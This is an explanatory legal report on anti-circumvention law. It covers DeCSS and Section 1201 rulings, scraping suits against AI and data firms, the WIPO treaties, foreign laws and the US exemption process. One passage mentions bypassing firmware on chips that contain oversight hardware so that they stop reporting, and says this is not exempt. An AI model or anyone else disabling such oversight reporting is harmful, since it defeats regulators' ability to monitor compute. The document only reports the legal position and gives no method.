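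The Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech, since programmers can read it and learn from it. But a person can run DeCSS without understanding its code, and the court held that the ban targeted what the program does when it runs. The court therefore treated the law as content-neutral, meaning that it does not single out speech for the ideas it expresses. Such a law must serve a substantial government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, a far easier test to meet than the one for censorship of ideas. The court found that protecting copyrighted works from unauthorised access was a sufficient interest.

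Corley also argued that the ban obstructed fair use. The court replied that fair use does not entitle anyone to copy by the best available method. A film critic could still quote the dialogue or film the screen. Those methods work for a review but are less helpful to someone who needs the digital file itself, such as a researcher looking for a flaw in the encryption.

The second challenge came from people in roughly that position. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, studies security flaws in commercial devices and wanted to publish his methods. Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to build a device for saving and editing high-definition video, which meant decrypting the signal between a video source and a television. In 2016 they sued the Department of Justice. They argued that Section 1201 stops much lawful speech that depends on fair use, and that the exemption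 process, held every three years, makes people ask an official for permission to speak.

In 2019 the trial judge, Emmet Sullivan, dismissed their challenge to the statute as a whole but let them continue with claims about their own projects. He later refused to suspend the law for them during the case, and the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) upheld that refusal in December 2022. By then the Librarian of Congress had granted an exemption for research like Green's, and the government had conceded that his planned book would not break the ban on tools. The court thought Huang's remaining claim was likely to fail. Like the Second Circuit, it held that the law targets the function of code, and it accepted that Huang's device would probably lead to widespread piracy.

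In August 2024, the same court rejected the challenge to the whole statute. Green and Huang had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and the court held that they had not come close. It regarded circumvention and trafficking as conduct, and preventing piracy as a legitimate use of the law that far outweighed any unconstitutional ones. It also rejected the comparison with a licence to speak, because the Librarian decides who may bypass a lock, not what anyone may say. People who could not get an exemption still had other lawful ways to reach most works.

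The 2024 ruling still allows an individual to argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to her. She would need a specific project that counts as protected speech, and would have to show that no exemption covers it and that no other way to access the work is adequate. Her chances would probably be better against the ban on circumvention than against the ban on tools. If she unlocks a work herself and publishes only her findings, the government cannot easily argue that she is giving pirates tools, the argument that defeated Corley and Huang.

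### Scrapers and locks on public pages

Since 2025 the argument has moved to scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, often to train or supply AI systems. In these cases anyone can view the work for free, and the lock is meant to keep out machines or prevent downloads. Nearly all the rulings so far come from the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they describe a violation.

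| Case | Alleged lock | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis's claim in the OpenAI litigation, New York | robots.txt | Dismissed at the pleading stage, December 2025 |
| *Google v. SerpApi*, California | SearchGuard | Claims over results without copyrighted content dismissed for good, July 2026; the rest dismissed in November, with leave to amend by 30 November |
| *Reddit v. SerpApi*, New York | SearchGuard | Two of three Section 1201 claims survived the pleading stage, summer 2026 |
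| *Cordova v. Huneault*, California | YouTube's download protection | Claim survived the pleading stage |
| *Sony Music v. Uncharted Labs*, New York | YouTube's rolling cipher | Claim survived the pleading stage, April 2026 |
| *UMG v. Suno*, Massachusetts | YouTube's rolling cipher | Judge allowed the claim into the case, August 2026 |
| *Yout v. RIAA*, Connecticut | YouTube's rolling cipher | Yout's suit dismissed in 2022; appeal argued in February 2024 and still pending in spring 2026 |

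One easy case concerned robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files by ignoring them. Judge Sidney Stein compared such a file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A program that ignores the file reaches the page without a key or a password, so there is nothing to circumvent.

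Google's SearchGuard sends a small test program to visitors it does not recognise, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns the answer without the user noticing, while most automated systems fail and get no results. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people that sells search results as data, allegedly disguised its queries as human ones and shared one solved test with many other browsers.

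Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that this could be circumvention and that Google could sue without owning the copyrights. Search Engine Journal also reports her view that a lock need not be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material. Google still lost in July because of the content SearchGuard protected. It had described its results as compilations of public information, only some of which came with a panel that "may contain some copyrighted content". SearchGuard protected no copyrighted work on pages without such content, and Google could not fix that by amending its complaint. For panels that did show a copyrighted picture, Google had not explained how the picture's owner had authorised SearchGuard, as the statute requires.

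Google tried again in August, citing its licence from the discussion site Reddit, deals with two unnamed companies and its own privacy policy. The judge rejected all four on 9 November (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026), but has not held that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. The case ends for good if Google does not file a new complaint by the deadline (Schwartz, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026). The judge's demand for detail matters partly because of the amounts at stake. SerpApi calculated that the minimum damages of $200 per act, applied to Google's own count of queries, came to $7.06 trillion.

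Reddit has done better in a suit over the same lock. It sued SerpApi and one of its customers, the AI search company Perplexity, over Reddit posts that they took from Google's results. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Mike Masnick (2026) objected that users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi had scraped Google, not Reddit. The New York judge found that neither point defeated Reddit's claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge reasoned that Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself, and that the statute lets "any person injured" sue. Reddit had also set out specific terms in its agreements with users and with Google, from which the judge could infer that the owners had authorised measures like SearchGuard.

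SerpApi argued that a lock cannot control access to pages that any human can read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. The judge did not have to choose between the Federal and Ninth Circuits on whether a bypass must be tied to infringement, because Reddit's allegations met that requirement. Of the three Section 1201 claims, the judge dismissed only the one about tools for defeating copy controls, since SearchGuard doesn't restrict what people do with a page once they have it. Reddit also lost two state-law claims, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because federal copyright law overrides them.

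The YouTube cases depend on whether the site's lock controls access or only copying, because Section 1201 does not forbid getting past a lock that only controls copying. YouTube streams music and video for free but hides the address of each file with a changing code called a rolling cipher. Free programs such as YT-DLP can find and save the file. Record companies say that two AI music generators, Suno and Udio, used such programs to collect recordings for training.

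Suno relied on *Lexmark* to argue that the cipher does not control access, because anyone can play the recordings on YouTube. Saylor replied that, on the facts alleged, no route avoids the cipher, since YouTube's own player has to get through it too. By Suno's reasoning, he added, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. But he left open how YT-DLP works. If it uses a key that YouTube issues to every visitor, it might be using the authorised process, which is not circumvention. In the Udio case, Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, likewise could not classify the cipher without more evidence. A New York judge has also refused to dismiss a proposed class action over YouTube videos, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

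Whether a nexus is required could decide cases like these. If a court finds that training a model on the recordings is fair use, the copyright claim would fail, but where no nexus is required the circumvention claim could survive, with its own statutory damages. The same could happen in *Cordova v. Huneault*, where one YouTube creator sued another for ripping his videos to make commentary on them. The California court that allowed the claim to proceed has to follow *MDY*, so the commentator might win on fair use and still owe damages for the download.

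An appeals court may soon settle part of this question. Yout, a website that saves YouTube streams as files, sued the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) in 2020 for a declaration that its service was legal, after the RIAA had many of Yout's pages removed from Google's results. Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, summarizes the RIAA's position that permission to watch a stream is not permission to download the file. The trial judge found that Yout had not shown that it does not circumvent YouTube's protection. The Second Circuit heard the appeal in February 2024, and TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* still listed it as pending after a Supreme Court copyright ruling in March 2026. A decision would bind the New York courts hearing the Udio and Reddit cases, and Hellerstein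 has told the parties before him that they may raise it once it is issued.

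## What do the WIPO treaties require, and how do other countries' laws differ?

Most countries' anti-circumvention laws go back to one sentence that appears in almost the same words in two treaties, which members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted in December 1996. Article 11 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty covers locks used by authors. Article 18 of the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty covers locks used by performers and by producers of phonograms (sound recordings).

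WIPO (2025) counted 118 parties to the Copyright Treaty in January 2025, including the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. The Bahamas became the 119th in October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT)*. WIPO (2025) separately listed 114 parties to the companion treaty in March 2025, and The Bahamas (2026) announced that it would join that treaty too.

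### One sentence, read closely

Under Article 11 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, members must give "effective technological measures" a level of legal protection that is "adequate", and must offer "effective legal remedies" when someone circumvents them. The article covers measures that authors use "in connection with the exercise of their rights" and that restrict acts "not authorized by the authors concerned or permitted by law".

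The treaty does not define "adequate" or "effective". Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *The Case for Flexibility in Implementing the WIPO Internet Treaties* (2010) that the treaty can't require perfect protection, since every lock can be broken. He argues that a national law complies if a reasonable person would see it as giving some real protection. Damages and injunctions might be enough. The treaty's article on enforcement requires remedies that deter further infringements, but no article mentions criminal penalties.

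The phrase "effective technological measures" raises a question American courts faced over DVD encryption, which is whether the law protects a lock that everybody can open. Geist thinks a plainly ineffective lock would be unlikely to merit protection under the treaty. If so, a country could refuse to protect such a lock, though American courts have declined to do so.

The lock must also be one that authors use in exercising their rights. A printer maker can call itself the author of the program in its printer, but its claim is weak if the lock only keeps out rival cartridges. The treaty does not cover a lock that a regulator requires for its own purposes, so it neither requires countries to protect oversight hardware nor prevents them from doing so.

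Lawyers have argued most about the closing words, "not authorized by the authors concerned or permitted by law". Taken literally, they limit the duty to locks on acts that the law does not permit. The treaty would therefore not require a country to ban a professor from breaking a DVD lock to copy a clip she may lawfully show. Ian Kerr, another Canadian law professor, whose study Geist quotes, thought that on this reading Article 11 covers only bypasses that result in infringement. He acknowledged a rival reading, under which the law must protect any lock that limits access, in effect giving owners a new right to control access.

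Article 12 of the treaty supports the rival, strict reading. It prohibits removing the electronic information that identifies a work and its owner, but only if the person knows, or in a civil case should know, that this will "induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement". The drafters could have put the same condition into Article 11 and did not. Still, the closing words of Article 11 must have some effect, and it is hard to see what "permitted by law" adds on the strict reading.

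### The ban on tools that dropped out

Article 11 refers to circumvention but does not mention tools. This is odd, because the first American proposal covered only tools, not users' own acts of circumvention. According to Geist's account of the negotiations, the United States proposed in February 1996 to outlaw devices and services whose "primary purpose or effect" was circumvention. Argentina and Brazil wanted to ban both the act and the tools, but only for copy controls.

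Neither approach won much support at the last preparatory meeting, in May. Thailand's delegates compared the proposals to past attempts to ban video recorders. Singapore's delegates thought the proposals would interfere with legitimate uses, and Nigeria's, speaking for the African countries, asked the committee to reconsider their effect on access to knowledge. The meeting ended without a recommendation on the subject.

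The diplomatic conference that December nevertheless started from a draft, backed by the United States, against "protection-defeating devices". Ghana's delegates wanted it dropped or cut back. Canada's delegates objected that it would cause trouble for sellers of equipment with significant lawful uses. South Africa then offered shorter wording with no reference to devices or services, and this became the basis of the text the conference adopted unanimously.

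Geist concludes that the treaties do not require a ban on circumvention tools. Mihály Ficsor, secretary to the conference, disagrees. He maintains that the negotiators had agreed all along that protection must cover access controls and the trade in devices. Others who share his view add that users bypass locks at home, where nobody can police them, so a law that does not restrict suppliers can hardly be "adequate".

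That is a good reason for a country to ban tools, but a weaker reason to think the treaty requires it to. The delegates considered an explicit ban and chose wording that omits it. But several of the objectors wanted a narrower ban, for example on devices whose sole purpose is circumvention, so the record does not show that the omission was meant to exempt all tools. The treaty sets up no tribunal to settle the question, so in practice each member decides what counts as adequate protection, subject to pressure from its trading partners.

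### What trade agreements added

The United States used trade agreements to get much of what it had failed to get in Geneva. Its 2004 agreement with Australia is typical. Weatherall (2004) pointed out that the agreement's counterpart to Article 11 runs to two and a half single-spaced pages, which is unusually detailed for a treaty, since treaties normally leave each country room to draft its own law.

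The clause, Article 17.4.7, opens with the same promise of adequate protection and effective remedies as the WIPO text. But the WIPO text refers to acts that are not authorised "or permitted by law", while the Australian Parliament's *Article 17.4.7 of the Australia-United States Free Trade Agreement* refers only to "unauthorised acts". Each country must impose liability on anyone who "knowingly, or having reasonable grounds to know, circumvents without authority" an access control. OzLabs' *US-Australia FTA* shows that the clause also bans trafficking in tools, using the three tests of Section 1201 almost word for word, and requires criminal penalties. A violation does not depend on any copyright infringement. The agreement therefore settled the questions about tools, crimes and lawful uses that Article 11 had left open.

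An Australian statute of 2000 banned circumvention tools but not the act of circumvention, and defined a protected lock as one that prevents or inhibits infringement. In *Stevens v Sony* (2005), Australia's highest court considered chips that let a PlayStation run copied and foreign discs. It held that the console's check was not a protected lock, because it did not stop anyone from copying a disc and only made the copy useless on an unmodified console. By then Australia had promised the United States a stricter law, and a ban on bypassing access controls took effect in January 2007.

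Australia did make some exceptions within its obligations. The new law does not protect region codes on films and games to the extent that they block discs lawfully bought abroad. It also does not protect locks on a machine's built-in software that restrict the use of other goods or services with the machine. The makers of the garage doors and toner cartridges in the American cases would have had little chance in an Australian court.

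Later trade agreements vary in how many exceptions they allow. The 2007 agreement between the United States and South Korea limits them to a fixed list. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada) lets countries add permanent exceptions, which Project DISCO's *The Circuitous Journey of Circumvention Exceptions in Trade Agreements* considers an improvement. *International Intellectual Property after the New NAFTA* is more critical, saying that CUSMA restricts exceptions more than the WIPO treaties "or any other agreement". It is right about the WIPO treaties, but the Korean agreement looks at least as strict.

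Governments can also enforce these agreements against one another. CUSMA's intellectual property obligations come under its general procedure for disputes between governments, in which the winner may eventually withdraw trade benefits from the loser (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The WIPO treaty does not provide for this penalty.

In 2017, the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. The remaining eleven, including Australia, Canada and Japan, kept most of the text but suspended the article on technological measures, which showed how much such rules reflected American policy.

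### Seven versions of the rule

| Law | Link to infringement | Ban on tools | Criminal penalties | How exceptions work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most works | The lock must serve to prevent acts that need the rightsholder's permission | Yes | Left to member states | The state must make rightsholders help certain users |
| EU, software | No separate ban on the act | Only if circumvention is the tool's sole intended purpose | Left to member states | None needed for the act |
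| UK | As in the EU; a dealer in software tools must have reason to expect infringing copies | Yes | Tools and services, up to two years | The user complains to a minister |
| Canada | None | Yes | Knowing and commercial violations, up to five years | Listed in the statute; regulations can add more |
| Australia | The owner must use the lock in connection with copyright; some product locks excluded | Yes | Tools, up to five years; a fine for bypassing for profit | Listed in the statute and regulations |
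| Japan | Bypassing an access control is lawful if it does not unreasonably harm the rightsholder | Yes | Tools and commercial services, up to three or five years | Mostly through the test of harm |
| India | The person must intend to infringe | No | The act, up to two years and a fine | Any purpose that the copyright statute does not expressly prohibit |

The European Union's main rule is Article 6 of the 2001 Copyright Directive, which member states had to write into their own law. It bans circumvention by anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, what they are doing. It also bans commercial dealing in circumvention tools, which are defined by three tests much like the American ones.

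The EU directive treats exceptions differently from American law. In the United States, a person with an exemption may break the lock. Under Article 6(4), a European teacher or library may not, but if the rightsholder doesn't voluntarily provide a way to make the permitted use, the government must ensure that it does. This duty covers only some copyright exceptions, and it doesn't apply to works that people obtain on demand under a contract, which includes most streaming. A 2019 directive removed that last restriction for some teaching, preservation and research uses. Users don't have to find an illegal tool, but they depend on the rightsholder to cooperate and on officials to enforce the duty.

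In the EU, computer programs come under an older, milder rule from 1991. It requires remedies against people who circulate tools whose "sole intended purpose" is to defeat a program's protection, or who hold such tools for commercial purposes. It does not ban users from defeating the protection themselves. A tool with one real lawful purpose can escape this rule, though it might still fail the three tests in Section 1201. Geist recounts that the European Commission's delegates held up the rule as a model in the 1995 WIPO talks.

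Many products contain both a program and other works, and in *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice had to decide which rule applied to video games. Nintendo's consoles ran only games that had an encrypted code. PC Box, an Italian retailer, sold devices that bypassed this check. It argued that customers wanted to run independent software and play music and films, and that Nintendo's real aim was to stop them.

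The court held that a game is more than a program, because it also has pictures and sound, so the stricter 2001 directive applied. A protected lock could be partly in the console and partly in the game. But the law protects a lock only so far as it is a proportionate way to prevent acts that need the rightsholder's permission. National judges must ask whether another lock, at comparable cost, would protect the games equally well while interfering less with lawful activities. They should also look at how often buyers use devices that bypass the lock to play pirated games, and how often they use them for something else.

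No American court applies quite this test. It resembles the Federal Circuit's concern with infringement, but it also lets a judge examine the design of the lock. It may not help many sellers. When the case returned to Milan, the Italian court ruled for Nintendo in 2015.

The United Kingdom wrote both European rules into its copyright statute and kept them after leaving the EU. A person who bypasses a lock on a film can be sued but not prosecuted, because the criminal offence covers only dealing in tools and services. If a lock prevents a use that the statute lists as lawful, the user may complain to the Secretary of State, who can order the rightsholder to provide a way to make that use.

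Canada took much longer to legislate. A 2005 bill would have banned circumvention only for the purpose of infringing copyright. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Slouching Toward WIPO* (2006), the US Trade Representative and rightsholders' lobbyists denounced it as non-compliant with the WIPO treaties. The bill died in Parliament, as did a 2008 successor. Geist thought the third attempt, in 2010, was even more restrictive than the American law. The government reintroduced most of that bill, and the new version passed in 2012.

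Canadian law doesn't require a link between circumvention and copyright infringement. In *Nintendo v. King* (2017), the Federal Court held that an access control need not prevent copying, and it accepted the physical shape of a game cartridge as part of one. However, a rightsholder can't seek statutory damages from individuals who bypass a lock for their own private purposes.

Two amendments of November 2024 loosened the Canadian ban. One lets people bypass a lock on a product's software solely to diagnose, maintain or repair the product. The other extends an existing exception for making programs work together to cover the devices that contain them. The repair amendment lifts the ban on bypassing the lock but not the ban on selling tools for doing so, so a farmer may now unlock her tractor to repair it, but no one may sell her a tool to unlock it.

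Even Canada's recent reforms may conflict with CUSMA. CIPPIC (2025), a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, told the government that they are incompatible with the agreement's rule on technological measures and asked it to renegotiate. Canada could argue that CUSMA permits additional exceptions. Mexico avoided this risk by adopting a law modelled on the American system in 2020. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2020), a digital rights group, said the law was adopted without meaningful debate.

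Japan regulates circumvention through its copyright and unfair competition statutes, both of which punish suppliers. At the end of 2018 it added a rule against bypassing access controls, although its trading partners had by then suspended the clause that called for one. The rule carries no criminal penalty. It exempts necessary research on the locks and any other bypass that does not unreasonably harm the rightsholder, so judges must decide what counts as unreasonable harm.

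India went furthest in tying its law to copyright. Section 65A, added in 2012, punishes a person who bypasses a lock "with the intention of infringing" the rights it protects. It does not ban tools for bypassing locks. Someone who helps another person bypass a lock for a lawful purpose must record that person's name, address and purpose. A repair shop could easily comply, but the duty might deter an anonymous website from offering a free program.

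India joined the WIPO Copyright Treaty in December 2018 without adding a ban on circumvention tools. Switzerland bans bypassing locks, but its law forbids enforcing that ban against anyone who does so solely for a lawful use. These laws make it difficult to argue that the treaty plainly requires the American model, though they don't prove that Geist's reading is correct, since a country can join a treaty and break it.

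### Tariffs and the argument for repeal

Several countries adopted their anti-circumvention laws partly to keep good access to the American market. When the Trump administration imposed new tariffs in 2025, the Canadian writer and activist Cory Doctorow argued that this bargain no longer held and that Canada should repeal its law. Canadian companies could then sell tools for unlocking American phones, tractors and printers. He reasoned that retaliatory tariffs make imports more expensive for Canadians, while repeal would save them money and reduce the profits American companies make from their locks.

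Doctorow took the argument to senior technology staff from Canada's federal ministries in January 2026. In the transcript, *Disenshittification Nation* (Doctorow, 2026), he presents the plan as a defence against Trump that could also earn Canada billions of dollars. *Digital elbows up* (Soltys, 2026) summed up his advice as "jailbreak Canada"; jailbreaking a device means removing its maker's restrictions. By August he was stressing that concessions to Washington gain Canada nothing. In *How Canada can help Americans and defeat America* (Doctorow, 2026), he recalls that Trump replaced the old North American trade agreement with one that favoured the United States even more, then attacked the new one too.

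The legal objection to complete repeal is that it would breach Canada's obligations to countries other than the United States, which have done nothing to provoke it. The WIPO Copyright Treaty allows no reservations, so a member cannot drop Article 11 and keep the rest, though it can leave the whole treaty a year after giving notice. Lewik's *Protection of technological measures* shows that Canada's trade agreement with the EU also requires protection for technological measures.

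If Geist is right about Article 11, the WIPO treaties would probably allow Canada a milder law like India's, but its trade agreements would not. India's law does not ban circumvention tools, whereas Canada's agreement with the EU requires protection against their manufacture, import and distribution, and CUSMA requires bans on both the tools and the act of circumvention. Supporters of repeal can argue that American tariffs have released Canada from CUSMA, but one party's breach does not automatically cancel a treaty, and the tariffs do not affect what Canada owes the EU. If Canada stopped complying, it would invite a formal complaint and, whatever the outcome, further tariffs. The IIPA (2025), an alliance of American copyright industries, told the US government during its review of CUSMA that Canada and Mexico had not yet fully carried out their copyright obligations.

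If Canada repealed its ban, a Canadian company could sell circumvention tools at home and in other countries that allowed them. Section 1201 would still forbid importing them into the United States, the largest market for many of the products involved, or offering them to the public there. American customers might download the tools anyway, but a company with American assets or employees could not safely sell to them. Repeal would also remove protection from films and music, unless Parliament kept the ban for bypasses that lead to infringement. Repairers and makers of rival parts could get most of what they want from that narrower change, if it also legalised tools for lawful uses.

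No government appears to have repealed its anti-circumvention law in response to the tariffs, and Canada's two exceptions predate them. Canada turned to Europe after its trade talks with Washington collapsed. Geist (2026), in *Elbows Up With Europe Too*, expected this move to replace American pressure over digital policy with European pressure. The two sides concluded Canada's first Digital Trade Agreement at a summit in Montreal in late October (Geist, 2026, *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281*).

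## How does the three-yearly exemption process work, and what has it allowed?

An American who wants to bypass an access control to repair something usually needs an exemption that lasts three years. The House Commerce Committee proposed the exemption procedure in 1998 as a "fail-safe", because it feared that a flat ban on circumvention might undermine fair use. Canada wrote its 2024 exception for repair into its copyright statute, where it stays until Parliament removes it.

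The Librarian of Congress grants the exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register (2008), the first set ran from 28 October 2000 to 28 October 2003. It contained only two exemptions, one for reading the lists of websites that filtering software blocks and one for works whose access controls had broken or become obsolete. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended more than two dozen.

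### One cycle, from petition to rule

The cycle that ended in 2024 took almost seventeen months. The current one follows nearly the same calendar, and its exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

| Stage | 2024 cycle | 2027 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 8 June 2023 | 9 June 2026 |
| Petitions, and comments on renewals | 7 July to 25 August 2023 | 24 August and 28 September 2026 |
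| Notice of proposed classes | 19 October 2023 | 28 October 2026 |
| Supporters' comments | 22 December 2023 | 7 December 2026 |
| Opponents' comments | 20 February 2024 | 22 February 2027 |
| Replies | 19 March 2024 | 22 March 2027 |
| Hearings | 16–18 April 2024 | Spring 2027 |
| Advice from the Commerce Department | 24 September 2024 | |
| Register's recommendation | 18 October 2024 | |
| Librarian's rule | 28 October 2024 | October 2027 |

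A petition for a new exemption can be short. Under the instructions in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), petitioners describe the works they want to access, the device or service involved, their purpose, and what stops them. They submit their evidence later.

Until 2018, supporters had to prove the case for every existing exemption again in each cycle. Now anyone with relevant personal experience can petition for renewal in a paragraph or two, swearing that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the facts nor the law behind the exemption have changed materially. The Register then recommends renewal unless an opponent shows "meaningful opposition", which means evidence of a new development, such as a court ruling or a new business model, that makes the earlier record unreliable. Speculation does not qualify, nor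 does a complaint that some users go beyond what the exemption allows.

The Office next publishes a notice that lists the exemptions it expects to renew and groups the other proposals into classes. Supporters file their full case in the first round of comments and opponents answer in the second. Third-round replies may not raise new issues or evidence. At the 2024 hearings, held on Zoom, 41 people spoke for 19 groups. The Office then sent written questions to participants in two of the classes.

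The Register must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA cannot overrule her, and in 2024 she refused or narrowed several exemptions that it supported. She sends her recommendation, with draft wording, to the Librarian, who has almost always followed the Register's advice.

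### What a petitioner has to prove

Suppose a hospital technician wants to get past the lock on a scanner's software in order to repair the scanner. As the U.S. Copyright Office sets out the test, supporters of an exemption have to establish four points:

- copyright protects at least some of the software in the proposed class;
- repairing the scanner probably does not infringe copyright;
- the ban on circumvention is what prevents the repair, rather than a contract or a shortage of parts; and
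- the ban is harming users like the technician now, or probably will within the next three years.

The Register applies the second requirement strictly. A use that is only plausibly fair does not meet it, and she will not use the rulemaking to break new ground on fair use. Under the fourth requirement, she discounts "mere inconveniences" and individual cases.

The Register weighs five statutory factors when judging harm: the general availability of copyrighted works; their availability for non-profit archiving, preservation and education; the ban's effect on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research; the effect of circumvention on the works' market or value; and anything else the Librarian considers appropriate. The first factor can count against an exemption, since a studio might not release a film digitally without a lock. In 2021 the Register decided that the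 market factor does not cover damage to a company's reputation from the discovery of a security flaw.

Supporters must show that all this is more likely than not, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Office also expects them to supply most of the evidence, because they know most about their own difficulties. NTIA (2024) doubted that this is always fair. A device owner may know exactly what she can't do with her device but not how its lock works, and the maker has that information.

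The statute allows exemptions only for "a particular class" of works. Congress explained that "motion pictures" might be a suitable class but that Westerns would be too narrow. The Register also defines classes by who the users are and what they want to do, which lets her grant part of a request. In 2024, for example, petitioners asked for an exemption to repair all commercial and industrial equipment, but she recommended one only for food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants, such as soft-serve ice cream machines. NTIA had supported the broader class and warned against granting exemptions device by device, since new products appear faster than new exemptions.

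### What people may now unlock

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists 27 current exemptions. Several cover the use of short film clips for purposes such as documentaries, university teaching and non-commercial videos. Others let disability services caption films for students and let blind readers use electronic books with reading software. Libraries, archives and museums may unlock films, software and abandoned video games to preserve them.

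The largest group of exemptions covers devices. Owners may unlock phones to change networks, and may install other software on phones, tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. They may also get past locks to repair vehicles, tractors, consumer products and medical equipment. One exemption lets the owner of a 3D printer use another company's printing material. Michael Weinberg requested its renewal in August 2026, nobody objected, and the Office agreed, an outcome he welcomed in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026).

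Researchers at non-profit universities may break the locks on films and books to analyse them in bulk. In October 2026 the Copyright Office confirmed that this exemption lets them do so to assemble training data for AI models, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026). The exemption does not cover commercial AI companies.

The Register has repeatedly refused to let people copy discs they own into a more convenient format. *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, by Van der Sar, reports that petitioners are trying again in the current cycle. When the streaming service Funimation closed in 2024, buyers of its discs lost the digital copies that had come with them. Jayden Milne has asked for permission for owners to make one replacement from the disc. The replacement could be no better in quality than the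 lost copy, and the owner would have to destroy it if she sold the disc.

None of the repair or jailbreaking exemptions clearly covers data-centre processors, which are neither consumer products nor mobile devices. An owner who bypassed an access control to repair such a processor or run other software on it would probably not be exempt.

### Permission without tools

Exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention itself. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) confirms that the Librarian of Congress has no authority over the bans on trafficking in circumvention tools. The statute also bars defendants from using an exemption as a defense to a trafficking claim.

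Most people can't write their own circumvention software, and nobody may lawfully supply it to them. NTIA warned that without outside help an exemption may be worthless in practice for most of the people it is meant to benefit.

The Register has slightly loosened the rules on third-party help. The vehicle repair exemption used to require owners to do the work themselves. In 2018 the Acting Register recommended deleting that condition because there was "at least a plausible argument" that some assistance does not amount to a prohibited service. In 2021 the Register recommended letting others access a patient's medical device data on the patient's behalf. A mechanic can therefore argue that he sells repairs and that the bypass is incidental, but a company that sells the unlocking tool cannot make that argument.

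Congress has removed part of this obstacle once, for mobile phones. In 2012 the Librarian declined to extend the phone-unlocking exemption to newly bought phones, and more than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House. A 2014 statute restored the exemption and let another person unlock a phone at the owner's direction, but it did not legalise the general sale of circumvention tools.

### The security research exemption

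The exemption for security research first let researchers examine one kind of music CD and now lets them examine almost any program. Every version has required them to act in good faith.

| Year | What researchers could test | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Music CDs whose locks create or exploit security flaws in computers | First exemption for security work |
| 2010 | Video games on personal computers | Games replaced CDs; new conditions governed the use of findings |
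| 2012 | Nothing under a triennial exemption | The games exemption lapsed |
| 2015 | Programs in consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and some medical implants | Software in many devices added, with a delay and several conditions |
| 2018 | Programs on any lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator agrees | List of devices and delay removed; testing of other people's systems added |
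| 2021 | As in 2018 | Researchers no longer lost the exemption by breaking another law |
| 2024 | As in 2018 | Renewed unchanged |

The 2006 exemption followed the discovery that Sony BMG's copy-protected CDs installed hidden software on customers' computers. That exemption and its 2010 replacement each allowed testing of only one type of product.

The 2015 version was much broader but had more conditions. Researchers had to wait twelve months before starting, except on voting machines. They had to work in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm, and could test medical implants only if no patient was using or would use them. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the word "controlled", which had left it unclear whether a researcher could test a system in ordinary use.

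Until 2021, the research also had to comply with every other applicable law, so a researcher who broke an unrelated rule could lose the exemption and face a Section 1201 claim as well. Under the current text, researchers no longer lose the exemption by breaking another law, though they may still be liable under other laws, including the federal computer fraud statute.

To use the exemption for security research, a researcher must acquire the device lawfully or have permission from the system's owner or operator. Her sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. She must use what she learns mainly to promote security or safety, and must not use or keep it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. Unlike the permanent exception for encryption research, this exemption does not require her to ask the copyright owner first.

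On these terms, a researcher could buy a chip that contains oversight hardware and bypass its firmware lock to look for flaws. The exemption would not cover an owner who bypassed the lock to stop the chip from reporting. The computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin asked for another renewal in 2026 in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and the Office intends to recommend it.

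### Research on AI systems

The research exemption covers security flaws, but an AI system can also discriminate or give harmful answers without being attacked. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. His supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research; HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside security testers; and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. They widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, meaning good-faith tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output.

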